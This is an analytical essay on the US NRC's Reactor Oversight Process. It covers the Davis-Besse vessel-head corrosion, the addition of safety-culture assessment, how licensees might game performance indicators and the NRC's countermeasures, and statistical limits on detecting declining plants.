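A plant's column can depend on the timing of its findings as well as their colour. The NRC now counts a finding from the start of the quarter in which inspectors formally presented the problem, even if the agency decides the colour months later. In an example from its manual, a plant is in Column 3 because of a Yellow finding, which the licensee clears in the middle of the first quarter. Inspectors present a different problem in March, and the NRC rates it Yellow near the end of June. Both findings count for the first quarter, so the plant moves to Column 4. If inspectors had presented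 the second problem in April, the plant would have stayed in Column 3.

This backdating limits what a licensee can gain by delay. A finding also keeps its colour during an appeal unless the NRC changes it. But a long dispute over the preliminary colour still postpones the supplemental inspection.

A licensee that expects to lose its place in Column 1 may also be less willing to search for hidden faults. Since February 2002 the NRC has left certain old design faults out of the matrix if the licensee finds them through a voluntary review and corrects them within a reasonable time. The NRC still inspects the correction.

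### The case for discretion

Defenders of discretion can point out that the colours leave out a lot. Two plants can have the same White finding even if only one has alert managers, much as Rogers had argued about plants with the same SALP grade. Wilful violations do not enter the matrix on their own, but the NRC accepts that several together might justify a deviation. The agency also recognises that inspectors may find a type of failure that the designers never anticipated.

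The staff's failed attempt to define unacceptable performance is probably the best evidence for this view. They had good reason to want firm criteria, because the watch list had just been discredited for its vagueness, but they could not find measures reliable enough to justify closing a plant.

But discretion had also let managers delay action at Millstone and Salem. The deviation procedure is a reasonable compromise because it makes inaction harder. Before 2000, managers could leave a bad plant alone without explaining themselves to the public. They now need a written argument and the approval of the agency's top staff official to do less than the matrix prescribes. This safeguard is weakest for the optional actions in Column 4 and the decision to use Column 5, where managers can hold back without a deviation.

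### Where reactors stand now

On 13 March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced its assessments of 95 reactors for 2025. The 95 included Palisades in Michigan, which had regained its operational status but had not yet restarted. Ninety reactors were in Column 1 and five were in Column 2: Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project Unit 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

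The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) describes problems at three reactors. At Hope Creek, water had got into the lubricating oil system of an emergency diesel generator, and the licensee had failed to identify and correct the problem properly. The NRC planned a supplemental inspection there to check that the licensee had found the root cause, considered its wider implications and corrected it. At South Texas, poor maintenance instructions had led to several component failures. Workers at Summer had not refurbished a circuit breaker adequately, which left a cooling water pump unable to function.

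No reactor was in Columns 3 to 5, and none had been in the assessments for 2024 either.

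## Davis-Besse and the addition of safety culture, 2002 to 2006

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Reactor Oversight Process had been running for almost two years, and all of the plant's colour ratings were Green. The NRC had expected a poor safety culture to show up in those ratings. After Davis-Besse it could no longer rely on that, and in 2006 it began to look for weaknesses in safety culture more directly.

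### The hole in the vessel head

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor, and its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. The control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the vessel head, a steel lid 18 feet across. These nozzles can crack, and the NRC and the industry expected any water that leaked out to flash into steam and leave dry acid crystals, which do little harm to steel. But tests had shown that acid that stays wet could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year.

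FirstEnergy, the licensee, shut the reactor down in February 2002 to refuel it and inspect the nozzles. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published that September, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. On 5 March they found a cavity beside the nozzle that covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the steel.

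Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, about three-sixteenths of an inch thick, was still holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was meant to prevent corrosion, not to withstand pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Lochbaum reports that, by the agency's calculations, no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

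The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and there were many signs of a leak:

| Sign | Before | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of reactor water from unidentified sources | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then mostly 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid off the air coolers in the containment building | Seldom | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Changing the filters of the radiation monitors | Monthly | Sometimes daily, with rust in the filters from May 1999 |

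Workers also found boric acid on the vessel head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. FirstEnergy blamed leaking flanges above the head, although an inspection of the flanges in 1999 had found no leaks. In 2000 the acid was reddish brown, a sign of corroding steel. FirstEnergy took the cleaning equipment away after one day without consulting the engineer in charge, and reinstalled the head on schedule with acid still on it. The plant's quality auditors, who had looked only at the paperwork, praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head.

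As at Millstone, managers had cut costs for years. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after adjusting for inflation, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. Some problems never reached the corrective action program because whoever reported a problem often had to solve it.

### Running past the inspection date

In spring 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks could make a nozzle break off and leave a hole in the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked the licensees of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse the following spring.

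NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The agency had no specific guidance on shutdowns, so the staff used its guidance on licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them. In late November FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order. It later learned that the operator would have other duties.

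In 2004 GAO examined the risk estimate that the NRC had used. Agency staff put the chance of a nozzle breaking off at 0.02 per year and the chance that core damage would follow at 0.0027. The added core damage frequency was therefore

0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

more than five times the most the NRC would normally accept for a licence change. NRC officials argued that the risk would last only seven weeks. But the agency's written assessment put the added probability of core damage over those weeks at 5 in a million, ten times the limit in its guidance on relaxing a plant's technical requirements. GAO's consultants also found that the estimate left out corrosion of the head, and that it was probably too uncertain to be of much use.

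The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this. GAO could not settle the matter because the agency had kept no record of key meetings, including the one where it made the decision.

GAO did not necessarily think the decision was wrong, given what the NRC knew, but it criticised the standard of proof the NRC had used. The NRC believed it needed direct evidence of a leak before it could order a shutdown over a breach of the plant's leakage rules, but it could get that evidence only by shutting the plant down. Still, the delay lasted only seven weeks, so it does not explain why nobody had noticed the corrosion in the preceding years.

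### Why the indicators stayed Green

Most of the indicators did not measure the condition of the vessel head. Corrosion in thick steel does not cause scrams until the steel fails, and it does not stop a standby pump from starting. The indicator for radioactivity in the cooling water concerns the fuel, which was not the problem.

The leakage indicator was more relevant. It now covers leakage from identified sources, but the NRC task force applied it to unidentified leakage, which the plant's licence limited to 1 gallon a minute. The White threshold was half that limit, and the plant never crossed it after the new process began. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons (less than half a cup) a minute. That leak alone could have been almost 20 times as large without turning the indicator White.

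The task force noted that the peak leak rate of 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999 would have been rated White if the indicator had existed then, and that the NRC would have sent inspectors to review the cause. But most of that leakage came from a relief valve, so the inspectors might have been satisfied once FirstEnergy repaired the valve. A threshold based on the plant's own history would have worked better, because leakage stayed at two to four times its old level after the repair. Even that threshold would not have pointed to the vessel head, since the estimated nozzle leak accounts for only a small part of the increase.

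The new process also made the inspection reports less informative. In 1999 the resident inspectors had discussed the leakage or its effects in five consecutive reports. From 2000 on, reports could include only problems that were more than minor, and inspectors left out the leakage because it was within the legal limit. NRC inspectors made many Green findings at Davis-Besse, but none concerned leakage or boric acid. In September 2001 the agency cancelled its procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes, having used it at only 15 reactors in ten years.

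### What inspectors saw and did not pursue

NRC inspectors had better evidence than the indicators could provide. To work out what was happening, they needed to combine three facts: unidentified leakage had continued for years, steel was corroding somewhere in the containment building, and acid had been on the vessel head at three successive shutdowns with no convincing explanation. The task force concluded that the resident inspectors knew most or all of this by spring 2000.

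The senior resident inspector learned of the boric acid on the reactor vessel head at the start of the 2000 shutdown, but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He had reviewed FirstEnergy's boric acid programme the year before, after acid had corroded some nuts on a valve, and he trusted the company to deal with the problem. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rusty deposits. That inspector did not remember seeing it, but said that he would not have thought the deposits significant at the time.

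A team that inspected the corrective action program in February 2001 also missed the problem. It chose its sample from a list of shortened descriptions, and the entry for the acid mentioned only leakage from some holes, while the full report described about 15 gallons of reddish-brown deposits.

The regional office gave the plant little attention because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer and had several troubled plants to oversee. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998. In 1999 it received 1,422 hours of inspection, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. The resident inspectors' supervisor recorded symptoms of the leak in his logbook for about three years. He said he normally raised such matters at the daily regional meeting, but most senior managers did not remember them. None of the inspectors the task force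 interviewed had received training in boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking.

Better indicators would not have solved these problems, because the inspectors already had the evidence. They did not know what it meant, and the plant's good reputation gave their managers little reason to ask about it.

### The dispute over assessing safety culture

The task force concluded that the NRC and the industry could have prevented the damage. It blamed both for failing to learn from earlier leaks at other plants, FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for not putting together what it knew. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page records that senior managers endorsed all but two. In 2003 the agency told inspectors to review all of a licensee's problem reports, look for trends, and go back five years to find recurring faults.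 It also changed its rules for plants in extended shutdown. The rules had required a significant finding before a plant was placed under a special panel, but the NRC had placed Davis-Besse under one without such a finding.

GAO wanted the NRC to go further and assess safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they deserve. Its investigators thought this could give early warning of trouble at a plant whose results still looked good. The NRC refused, arguing that such assessments were subjective and would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that the agency could monitor trends without telling companies how to organise themselves, and that regulators in countries such as Finland and Canada already did so.

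The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse weakened its argument that safety culture was beyond a regulator's competence. Before it let the plant restart in March 2004, it examined whether FirstEnergy had improved its safety culture and used that judgment in its decision. It also required an independent assessment every year for the next five years. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17 percent of workers still thought that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement electricity.

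### Cross-cutting issues and the changes of 2006

In August 2004 the commissioners told the staff to cover safety culture more fully through cross-cutting issues, the NRC's term for weaknesses in human performance, problem solving or workers' freedom to raise concerns. The revised system took effect in 2006.

Under this system, an inspector who documents a finding also considers what contributed to it and, where appropriate, tags it with a "cross-cutting aspect". If mechanics fitted a generator belt badly because they ignored the instructions, the tag might be for human performance. NRC staff then count the tags at each plant and look for a common theme. Until 2014, staff who found a theme also had to answer further questions, which the NRC later described as subjective, before declaring a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

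Declaring an issue puts the NRC's concern about the licensee on the public record but does not change the plant's column in the Action Matrix. The 2006 rules also set out what the NRC could do if a licensee was slow to address the issue.

The other main change was to supplemental inspections, which now include a review of safety culture that becomes more demanding as a plant's results worsen:

| Inspection | Review of safety culture |
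|---|---|
| 95001 (Column 2) | Inspectors check that the licensee has considered whether weaknesses in its culture contributed to the problem |
| 95002 (Column 3) | Inspectors decide for themselves whether such weaknesses contributed |
| 95003 (Column 4) | Inspectors evaluate an assessment by a third party, then carry out their own, in as much depth as that evaluation suggests |

Some industry officials told GAO that the changes could make oversight too subjective, because culture is hard to measure. This objection is strongest for tags on Green findings, because an inspector has to infer the cause of a small mistake, and one mistake is weak evidence about a whole organisation. The number of tags also depends on how many findings inspectors write, which varied widely between the NRC's regions.

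Others GAO consulted expected the changes to give earlier warning of decline. The best argument for tags is that several small mistakes with the same cause can reveal a weakness that no single mistake would. GAO found that plants with poorer results from 2001 to 2005 also tended to have deficiencies in human performance and in finding and fixing problems, but this does not show that the deficiencies were visible before the results got worse.

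The NRC examined that question in 2014 and concluded that substantive cross-cutting issues had not been a precursor to declining performance. It also judged that the safety benefit did not justify the cost. These findings largely support the industry's objection, although some licensees may have avoided a decline because the NRC's warning made them act. The agency kept cross-cutting issues but changed the criteria for a theme and dropped the subjective questions. In 2025 its staff proposed simplifying the system further.

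The 2006 changes would probably not have exposed the problem at Davis-Besse. Inspectors had written no findings about the leakage or the acid, so they would have had nothing to tag on either subject. The plant stayed in Column 1 until the discovery, so it would not have had a supplemental inspection either. The 2003 instruction to look for recurring faults in the licensee's own reports was better suited to the problem, because it did not depend on a finding or a colour.

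### GAO's judgment of the whole process in 2006

In September 2006 GAO published a broader review of the Reactor Oversight Process. Its staff analysed NRC data for 2001 to 2005, studied 11 reactors at six sites in detail, and interviewed NRC officials, the industry and its critics. The results for the 103 operating reactors were:

| Measure | Result, 2001 to 2005 |
|---|---|
| Inspection findings | More than 4,000, about 97 percent of them Green |
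| White findings | 86 |
| Yellow or Red findings | 12 |
| Indicator reports outside the Green band | 156 of more than 30,000 |
| Reactors that received extra oversight at some point | 79 |
| Reactors that reached Column 4 | 5 |

GAO concluded that oversight had improved since 2000 and that inspections now focused on more important safety issues. More than three-quarters of the reactors had received extra oversight, so the NRC was using its graded responses. But the figures don't measure how many problems the agency missed, since Davis-Besse's Green results before March 2002 would have looked just like those of a well-run plant.

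GAO's main criticism was that the process was still not good enough at detecting a plant's decline before serious problems developed. NRC inspectors told GAO that the usual causes of decline were ineffective corrective action programs, human performance problems and complacent managers. GAO considered the safety-culture changes important but untested. It recommended that the NRC monitor them closely, strengthen them if necessary, and publish more information about safety culture at each plant. The NRC generally agreed.

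## Gaming of the indicators and the NRC's countermeasures

Licensees collect the figures for their own performance indicators, so they have several ways to keep an indicator Green without making the plant safer. A licensee could submit a false number, interpret an unclear definition in its own favour, or time its work so that an event falls just outside a definition. It could also concentrate on what the NRC counts and neglect the rest. NRC reviews from 2000, 2002 and 2026 describe reporting errors, as well as events missed because of a poor definition, but no case of a licensee deliberately manipulating an indicator.

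### State incentive schemes, 1987 to 1991

The NRC worried about gaming long before it had coloured indicators. Some state commissions that regulate electricity prices had begun to reward or penalise utilities for how their nuclear plants performed. They often measured performance by capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces. In 1987 the NRC's chairman told New York's commission that the agency did not object to such schemes in principle but had little evidence that they improved performance or safety. In 1990 the NRC told Congress that states should not use its SALP ratings or indicators to set these rewards and penalties.

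NRC staff explained the danger in a policy statement sent to the commissioners for approval in May 1991. (The text shares a file with an unrelated memo by Martin (1990), *Status of Staff Actions Related to the Diagnostic Evaluation at Palo Verde*.) One concern was that sharp thresholds might lead managers to keep a reactor running when it needed repairs, because a utility whose plant narrowly missed its target might have to pay much of the cost of replacement electricity. Short measurement periods could have a similar effect. If a state paid by SALP grade, a utility might look for quick ways to raise the grade instead of dealing with the problems behind it. The staff recommended a fairly wide band of acceptable performance with no reward or penalty, and suggested averaging results over three or four years.

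The staff believed that the existing schemes had only a small influence on safety, and the statement names no plant that a scheme had made less safe. It does show how much a scheme's design matters. Under a settlement in California, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant bore the risk of breakdowns and long shutdowns for 28 years, so neglecting maintenance would eventually have cost it money. New York used a sliding scale, which avoided a sudden penalty for narrowly missing a target.

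The Reactor Oversight Process has some of the features that the staff warned about. Its Green band resembles the neutral band they recommended, but it has a sharp edge, and many of the indicators cover only four quarters. A plant has little to lose from its first scram in a year but may have a lot to lose from its fourth. The temptation to game an indicator is therefore strongest at the plants closest to a threshold, where the NRC most needs accurate figures.

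### Errors in the reported figures

Apart from the lasting errors at some plants, most reporting mistakes in the 1999 pilot were minor. Travers attributed them largely to ambiguous definitions and the difficulty of collecting old data. Accuracy improved significantly by the end of the pilot, as expected if confusion caused the errors. Travers did not accuse any licensee of falsifying its figures.

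Although licensees report the indicators voluntarily, a federal regulation requires the information they give the NRC to be complete and accurate. How strictly the agency should apply this rule to indicators became an issue during the pilot, since heavy penalties for honest mistakes could make licensees reluctant to take part. The staff committed to deciding which kinds of error would lead to enforcement. They also extended the deadline for submitting data from 14 to 21 days after the end of each quarter, which gave licensees more time to check it.

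Before the new process started, the staff also began planning for cases where they no longer trusted a licensee's data. They could treat the indicator as invalid and add inspections to replace the missing information. This is a useful deterrent, because a company that hid a bad figure to avoid extra inspection could get the inspection anyway.

Early in the new process, inspectors examined how plants gathered their data as well as the results. According to the NRC's *Inspection Report Sections That Document the Reviews Done per TI 2515/144* (2001), inspectors at Arkansas Nuclear One checked whether the licensee was following the guidance for several indicators, including power changes and the unavailability of a safety system.

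### Manual scrams

After the commissioners decided to keep manual scrams in the indicator, the industry still worried that counting them might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. Zack Pate and representatives of two other industry bodies wrote jointly to the NRC about this in May 2000, according to the NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008). Diaz had warned about the problem for several years. In his published votes, he wanted the NRC to concentrate on what had led the operator to act, and to remind licensees that they were responsible for safety "PIs or no PIs" (performance indicators).

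Counting both manual and automatic scrams limits the temptation to wait, because if an operator waits and the automatic system shuts the reactor down, that scram counts too. Waiting helps the plant's figure only if the problem goes away or the operator can bring the reactor down more slowly. But this still rewards an operator for taking a chance, which is what the industry was worried about.

In October 2000 the NRC began a six-month trial at 21 reactors of an indicator that would count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams (NRC, *RIS 00-021*, 2000). It covered any unplanned shutdown that took the reactor from running to shut down within 15 minutes, whatever the method, so an operator would gain nothing by choosing another fast way to stop the reactor.

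The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that the old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams during the trial. Staff then reviewed licensees' reports of all 92 scrams in 2000 and found that the new indicator would probably have missed 13. With a simple clarification, it would have counted six of those. The working group of NRC and industry managers could not find a simple and effective wording to cover the other seven.

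The NRC also concluded that the new indicator would not reduce the risk of unintended consequences and would probably increase it. The 15-minute limit, for example, could have rewarded an operator who took 16 minutes. The agency kept the old indicator.

The trial compared two ways of counting shutdowns that had happened. A shutdown that an operator delayed or avoided might appear in neither count, so the trial did not settle whether operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. The NRC mentioned hesitation only as something people had suggested, and gave no example.

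### Scrams with loss of normal heat removal

The same trial exposed a worse problem with a second indicator, which counted scrams where the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat. Based on past experience, the NRC expected about 2.4 of these events at the trial plants in six months. Licensees reported two under the trial definition and none under the official one, but the NRC thought both should have counted under either definition.

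These two events are the clearest documented example of something important going uncounted because of how an indicator was defined. The NRC blamed the wording, which its working group had known was faulty before the trial, and did not suggest that the licensees had exploited it. The indicator was misleading regardless of motive, because the official figure for those plants was zero when it should have been two. NEI (2001) included a revised definition in its guideline for data from January 2002.

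The trial definition depended on whether the normal cooling path was available, not on whether operators chose to use it. Operators could therefore close certain valves to control how fast the reactor cooled without adding to the count, as long as they could reopen them. A definition based on their choice would have penalised them for a sensible precaution. However, the trial definition left out losses of normal cooling caused by grid failures, which can be among the more dangerous events.

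In 2007 the NRC replaced this indicator with the current one, for scrams with complications, which includes the loss of power to emergency equipment. The new indicator covers four quarters instead of 12. The NRC preferred the shorter period because it reflects more recent performance. But a shorter period also makes a single event easier to anticipate and more tempting to avoid, as the 1991 policy statement had warned.

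### Maintenance and unavailable equipment

The original indicators for standby safety systems counted an hour of planned maintenance the same as an hour of breakdown, so a licensee could improve its figure by doing less maintenance, even if this made its pumps less reliable. In 2002, NRC staff told an advisory subcommittee that they had found problems with the indicators over about two years of experience, and described a trial of a replacement.

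The replacement, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, changes the incentive because it also counts failures, as the generator in the earlier example shows. Suppose that mechanics spend an extra 65 hours on it over three years, which raises its time out of service from 1.2 to 1.5 percent, and that the work cuts its chance of failure from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. With the same weight of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the index changes by

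3.2 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.003 − 0.005) = −0.64 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

The generator would have looked worse on the old indicator, but it eventually looks better on the index. The hours out of service count at once, while the estimated chance of failure falls only as the generator builds up a better record, so a manager who wanted a good figure next quarter could still be tempted to postpone the work. Licensees also have a new reason to care about the weights, which come from their own risk models.

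### The 72-hour rule for power changes

The indicator for unplanned power changes excludes those that begin more than 72 hours after someone discovers the problem. This rule makes sense because a company that has spent three days preparing a repair is in better control than one that has to act immediately.

But the rule also rewards waiting. Suppose workers find a leaking valve at 9 a.m. on Monday and need to reduce power to repair it. The power reduction counts if they start it at 8 a.m. on Thursday, but not if they wait until 10 a.m. Those two hours may make no difference if the leak is stable, but they could matter if it is getting worse.

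*Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) records that the industry presented its own view of the indicator only two months after the process began. The NRC had already clarified the reporting instructions because of the pilot. The definition matters because power changes and safety system functional failures matched the agency's earlier judgments of the plants most closely in the staff's early test of the indicators, and the NRC regards both as leading indicators. If licensees learned to wait out the 72 hours, one of the few early warnings in the system would become less useful.

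King's account of 25 years of checking indicators includes no documented case of this. A single case would be hard to prove, because the licensee could nearly always say it needed the time to prepare. A pattern would be easier to find, because if licensees were waiting on purpose, the number of power reductions should jump just after the 72-hour mark. The NRC could look for that jump in the times recorded in operating logs, but King does not mention such a test.

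### Neglect of what the indicators leave out

A licensee might also move staff and money from work the indicators don't cover to work they do. The closest case is Davis-Besse, whose managers neglected the vessel head while the plant's indicators were Green. But the corrosion and the budget cuts began years before the indicators existed, so the indicators cannot have caused the neglect.

The NRC guards against gaming through its baseline inspection programme, which it designed to verify the indicators and cover what they leave out. Inspectors may well notice neglected equipment, but they are less likely to discover that a manager neglected it because its condition wasn't being measured, and none of the indicators tracks budgets, staffing or overdue repairs.

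### Settling disputed counts

The NRC's *IMC 0608* (2019), a chapter of its inspection manual, sets out the formal process for settling disputed counts, and the agency publishes the questions and answers on its website.

This makes it harder for licensees to interpret the indicators in their own favour. Once the NRC has ruled on an event, another licensee cannot easily count a similar one differently, and anyone can read the NRC's reasoning. The process also exposes faulty definitions, provided someone asks about them.

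Its weakness is that a licensee has most reason to ask a question when the answer could keep its indicator Green, and no reason to ask about an event it has quietly decided not to count. The answers may therefore exclude more events than they add, unless inspectors and outsiders press for more to be counted.

### The end of separate verification in 2026

Until 2026, inspectors checked the reported figures under a separate procedure, number 71151. King's staff reviewed its results as part of their wider study of the inspection programme and found that it had produced very few violations or findings since 2000. Most of these involved errors in checking and reporting data, and very few involved a figure that crossed a threshold and moved a plant to another column of the Action Matrix. Inspectors told the staff that the procedure took more time than its safety significance justified.

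King recommended ending the procedure and moving its important parts elsewhere. Resident inspectors would check indicators while monitoring the state of the plant, for which they would get modestly more time, and while reviewing how the licensee finds and fixes problems. Specialists would check the emergency preparedness indicators every two years. King still called verification fundamental to the process, but wanted inspectors to choose what to check based on the licensee's performance. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) recorded the commissioners' approval on 25 March.

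The change saves time on checks that seldom found anything, but it could make false reports harder to catch. Required checks happen even when everything seems fine, whereas inspectors who are free to choose will probably look at plants that already seem to be in trouble. A successful false report would keep a plant from looking that way.

### Is gaming rare or hard to detect?

The small number of findings could mean either that licensees rarely misreport figures or that inspectors miss most of the misreporting. The NRC would have five findings if licensees misreported five figures and inspectors caught them all, or if licensees misreported a hundred and inspectors caught one in 20. To tell which explanation is right, the NRC would need to know how often its checks catch a wrong figure. It could estimate this by having a second team recount a random sample from the original records. King's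 paper gives no such estimate.

There is good evidence that licensees report their scram figures honestly. They also have to report scrams to the NRC separately as events, and the staff used those reports in 2002 to test the proposed indicator. A licensee that left a scram out of its quarterly figure would contradict its own event report.

The long-term trends also look more like real improvement than manipulation. The average number of indicators outside the Green band per year was 86 percent lower in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014. Scrams fell less, with the yearly number since 2020 about half what it was in the first five years of the process. This difference can arise without manipulation, because it takes an unusual run of scrams to turn the scram indicator White, so a modest improvement has a large effect. If scrams happen at random, halving a reactor's average from one a year to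 one every two years cuts its chance of four or more in a year by roughly 90 percent.

Accident sequence precursors fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. The NRC calculates these itself, so licensees probably could not have produced that trend by adjusting their indicators.

King also reports that every indicator that left the Green band in the last ten years involved a plant transient, a sudden disturbance of the kind that inspectors follow up individually. The indicators for emergency drills and radiation exposure therefore seem to have stayed Green at every plant for a decade. Licensees may have become very good at both, or the thresholds may be too lenient, as some inspectors thought when the NRC set the one for drill participation. Licensees may also be counting in their own favour, because deciding whether a drill went well takes more judgment than deciding whether a reactor shut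 down.

The checks may also have kept licensees honest in their reporting. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* quotes a saying for new NRC inspectors: "expect what you inspect". If licensees took care over their data because they knew that someone would compare it with the logs, the low number of findings is a poor guide to what will happen with less verification.

False reporting is probably rare. Plants may also make decisions that change what there is to report, such as waiting 72 hours to reduce power or trying to avoid a scram. The evidence that these decisions are rare is much weaker, because verification cannot detect them.

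### The abandoned redesign of 2025

In June 2025 the NRC's staff planned to replace much of the indicator system. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed the first comprehensive review of the indicators since 2006. Licensees now collect far more data than they did in 2000, and the staff hoped to use it to create better indicators that covered more of each cornerstone. The staff would then decide which inspections the NRC still needed in areas the indicators did not reasonably cover.

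*Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025* (Geary, 2025) describes the first ideas the staff discussed. One was to stop using some or all of the indicators to move plants between columns and use them only to guide inspections. This would have weakened the motive for gaming, because a bad figure would no longer have lowered a plant's rating automatically. It would also have removed the fixed response that made the indicators hard for the NRC to ignore. The staff expected that verifying new indicators might take more time, even as other inspections shrank.

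Industry representatives thought the indicators could reflect risk better, but they worried about the work involved. Plants already send performance data to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, but the representatives said they would have to validate the same data more thoroughly before giving it to the NRC. They wanted any new indicators to save enough inspection time to justify the effort, and suggested that the existing indicators might replace some inspections.

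The staff soon gave up the plan. According to King, they realised after meetings with the industry that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits. The industry had told them that the NRC could already use plant data to plan inspections without new indicators. The staff turned instead to cutting the inspection programme directly, and decided to review the indicators one at a time from January 2026.

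The industry's argument has some force, since new definitions would have brought new disputes and reporting errors, as they did in 1999. But access to data is a weaker safeguard than an indicator. An indicator has a public definition and a threshold, and the NRC has to respond when a plant crosses it. Inspectors can look at other plant data when they choose, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether they did.

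Crowell voted for most of the inspection changes in March 2026, including the reorganised procedures for resident inspectors, but called the decision to drop the review a "missed opportunity". He had hoped the review would lead to a common approach to overseeing existing reactors and the new designs due to start operating over the next decade. The original plan would also have put better indicators in place before the NRC decided which inspections it could cut, but the commissioners approved the cuts with the old indicators still in use.

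## Does the process detect declining plants?

Even if every licensee reports its figures honestly, the Reactor Oversight Process can miss a plant that is getting worse, as it did at Davis-Besse. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence consists of plant histories, a few statistical studies and long-term industry trends, none of which fully tests the process.

### What a fair test needs

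To test whether the process detects declining plants, a researcher would first need a measure of decline that does not come from the process itself. If a plant counts as declining only once the NRC has moved it to Column 4, the process will seem to detect every decline. Accident sequence precursors are probably the best measure available because, according to King, the criteria for them have stayed much the same since 2000. They are not fully independent of the process, since some are faults that inspectors discovered, and undiscovered faults are not counted. But with 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, a researcher could check whether the plants involved had left Column 1 beforehand more often than other plants.

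The test would have to measure what share of declines the process flagged, how far in advance it flagged them, and how often it flagged a plant that was not declining. False alarms matter because a process that moved every plant to Column 2 would flag every decline but would be useless for telling which plants were declining. The NRC also backdates findings, which can make a warning look earlier than it was.

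### How much a scram count can show

Chance limits what the scram indicator can detect, as the earlier example of reactors averaging one and two scrams a year showed. If scrams happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. For a reactor that averages m scrams per 7,000 critical hours, the chance of a White indicator (four or more scrams in that time) is

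1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

The table treats 7,000 critical hours as one year and each year as separate.

| True average per year | Chance of White in a year | Chance of at least one White in three years | Average wait for a White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scram | 2% | 6% | 53 years |
| 2 scrams | 14% | 37% | 7 years |
| 3 scrams | 35% | 73% | 3 years |

Reactors averaged 1.05 scrams per 7,000 critical hours in 2010, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). If a typical reactor's true rate tripled from one to three, its indicator would still be Green in about two years out of three. The NRC checks a rolling total every quarter, so it would catch a decline somewhat sooner than the table suggests, but it would also get more false alarms.

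The industry's improvement has made the scram indicator less sensitive. Scrams are about half as common as they were in the early years of the process, but the White threshold has not changed. A reactor that averages one scram every two years could double its scram rate and still have only a 2 percent chance of a White rating in a given year.

False alarms also make up a large share of all alarms when few plants are declining. Suppose that 90 sound reactors average one scram a year and five declining ones average two. In a typical year, the sound reactors would produce 1.7 White indicators and the declining ones 0.7, so about 70 percent of the Whites would come from sound reactors. This is a good reason for the mild response in Column 2, where inspectors first check what caused the problem.

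Inspections and other indicators can catch problems that the scram count misses, but some of the indicators rarely change. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) reports that four of the 15 indicators it examined stayed Green at every plant from 2001 to 2005. No indicator turned Yellow or Red at any plant, and at 46 plants every indicator stayed Green. An indicator that is always Green might still register a drastic failure, but it cannot show which plants are declining.

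### What gave the first warning at six plants

The plants in the next table all got into serious trouble. The last column comes from *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a review of the process's first 40 quarters that Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in January 2011.

| Plant | First major warning | Recovery | Share of the first 40 quarters in Column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
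| Indian Point 2, New York | Event: a steam generator tube failed in February 2000 | About 2 years in Column 4 | 55% |
| Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | Event: a cooling system valve failed to open in October 2010 | About 3 years in Column 4 | 54% (of 13 quarters) |
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | Inspection: a Yellow finding for poor flood protection in 2010 | 12 quarters in the special process for shut-down plants | 52.5% |
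| San Onofre 3, California | Event: a steam generator tube leaked in January 2012 | Never restarted | 100% |
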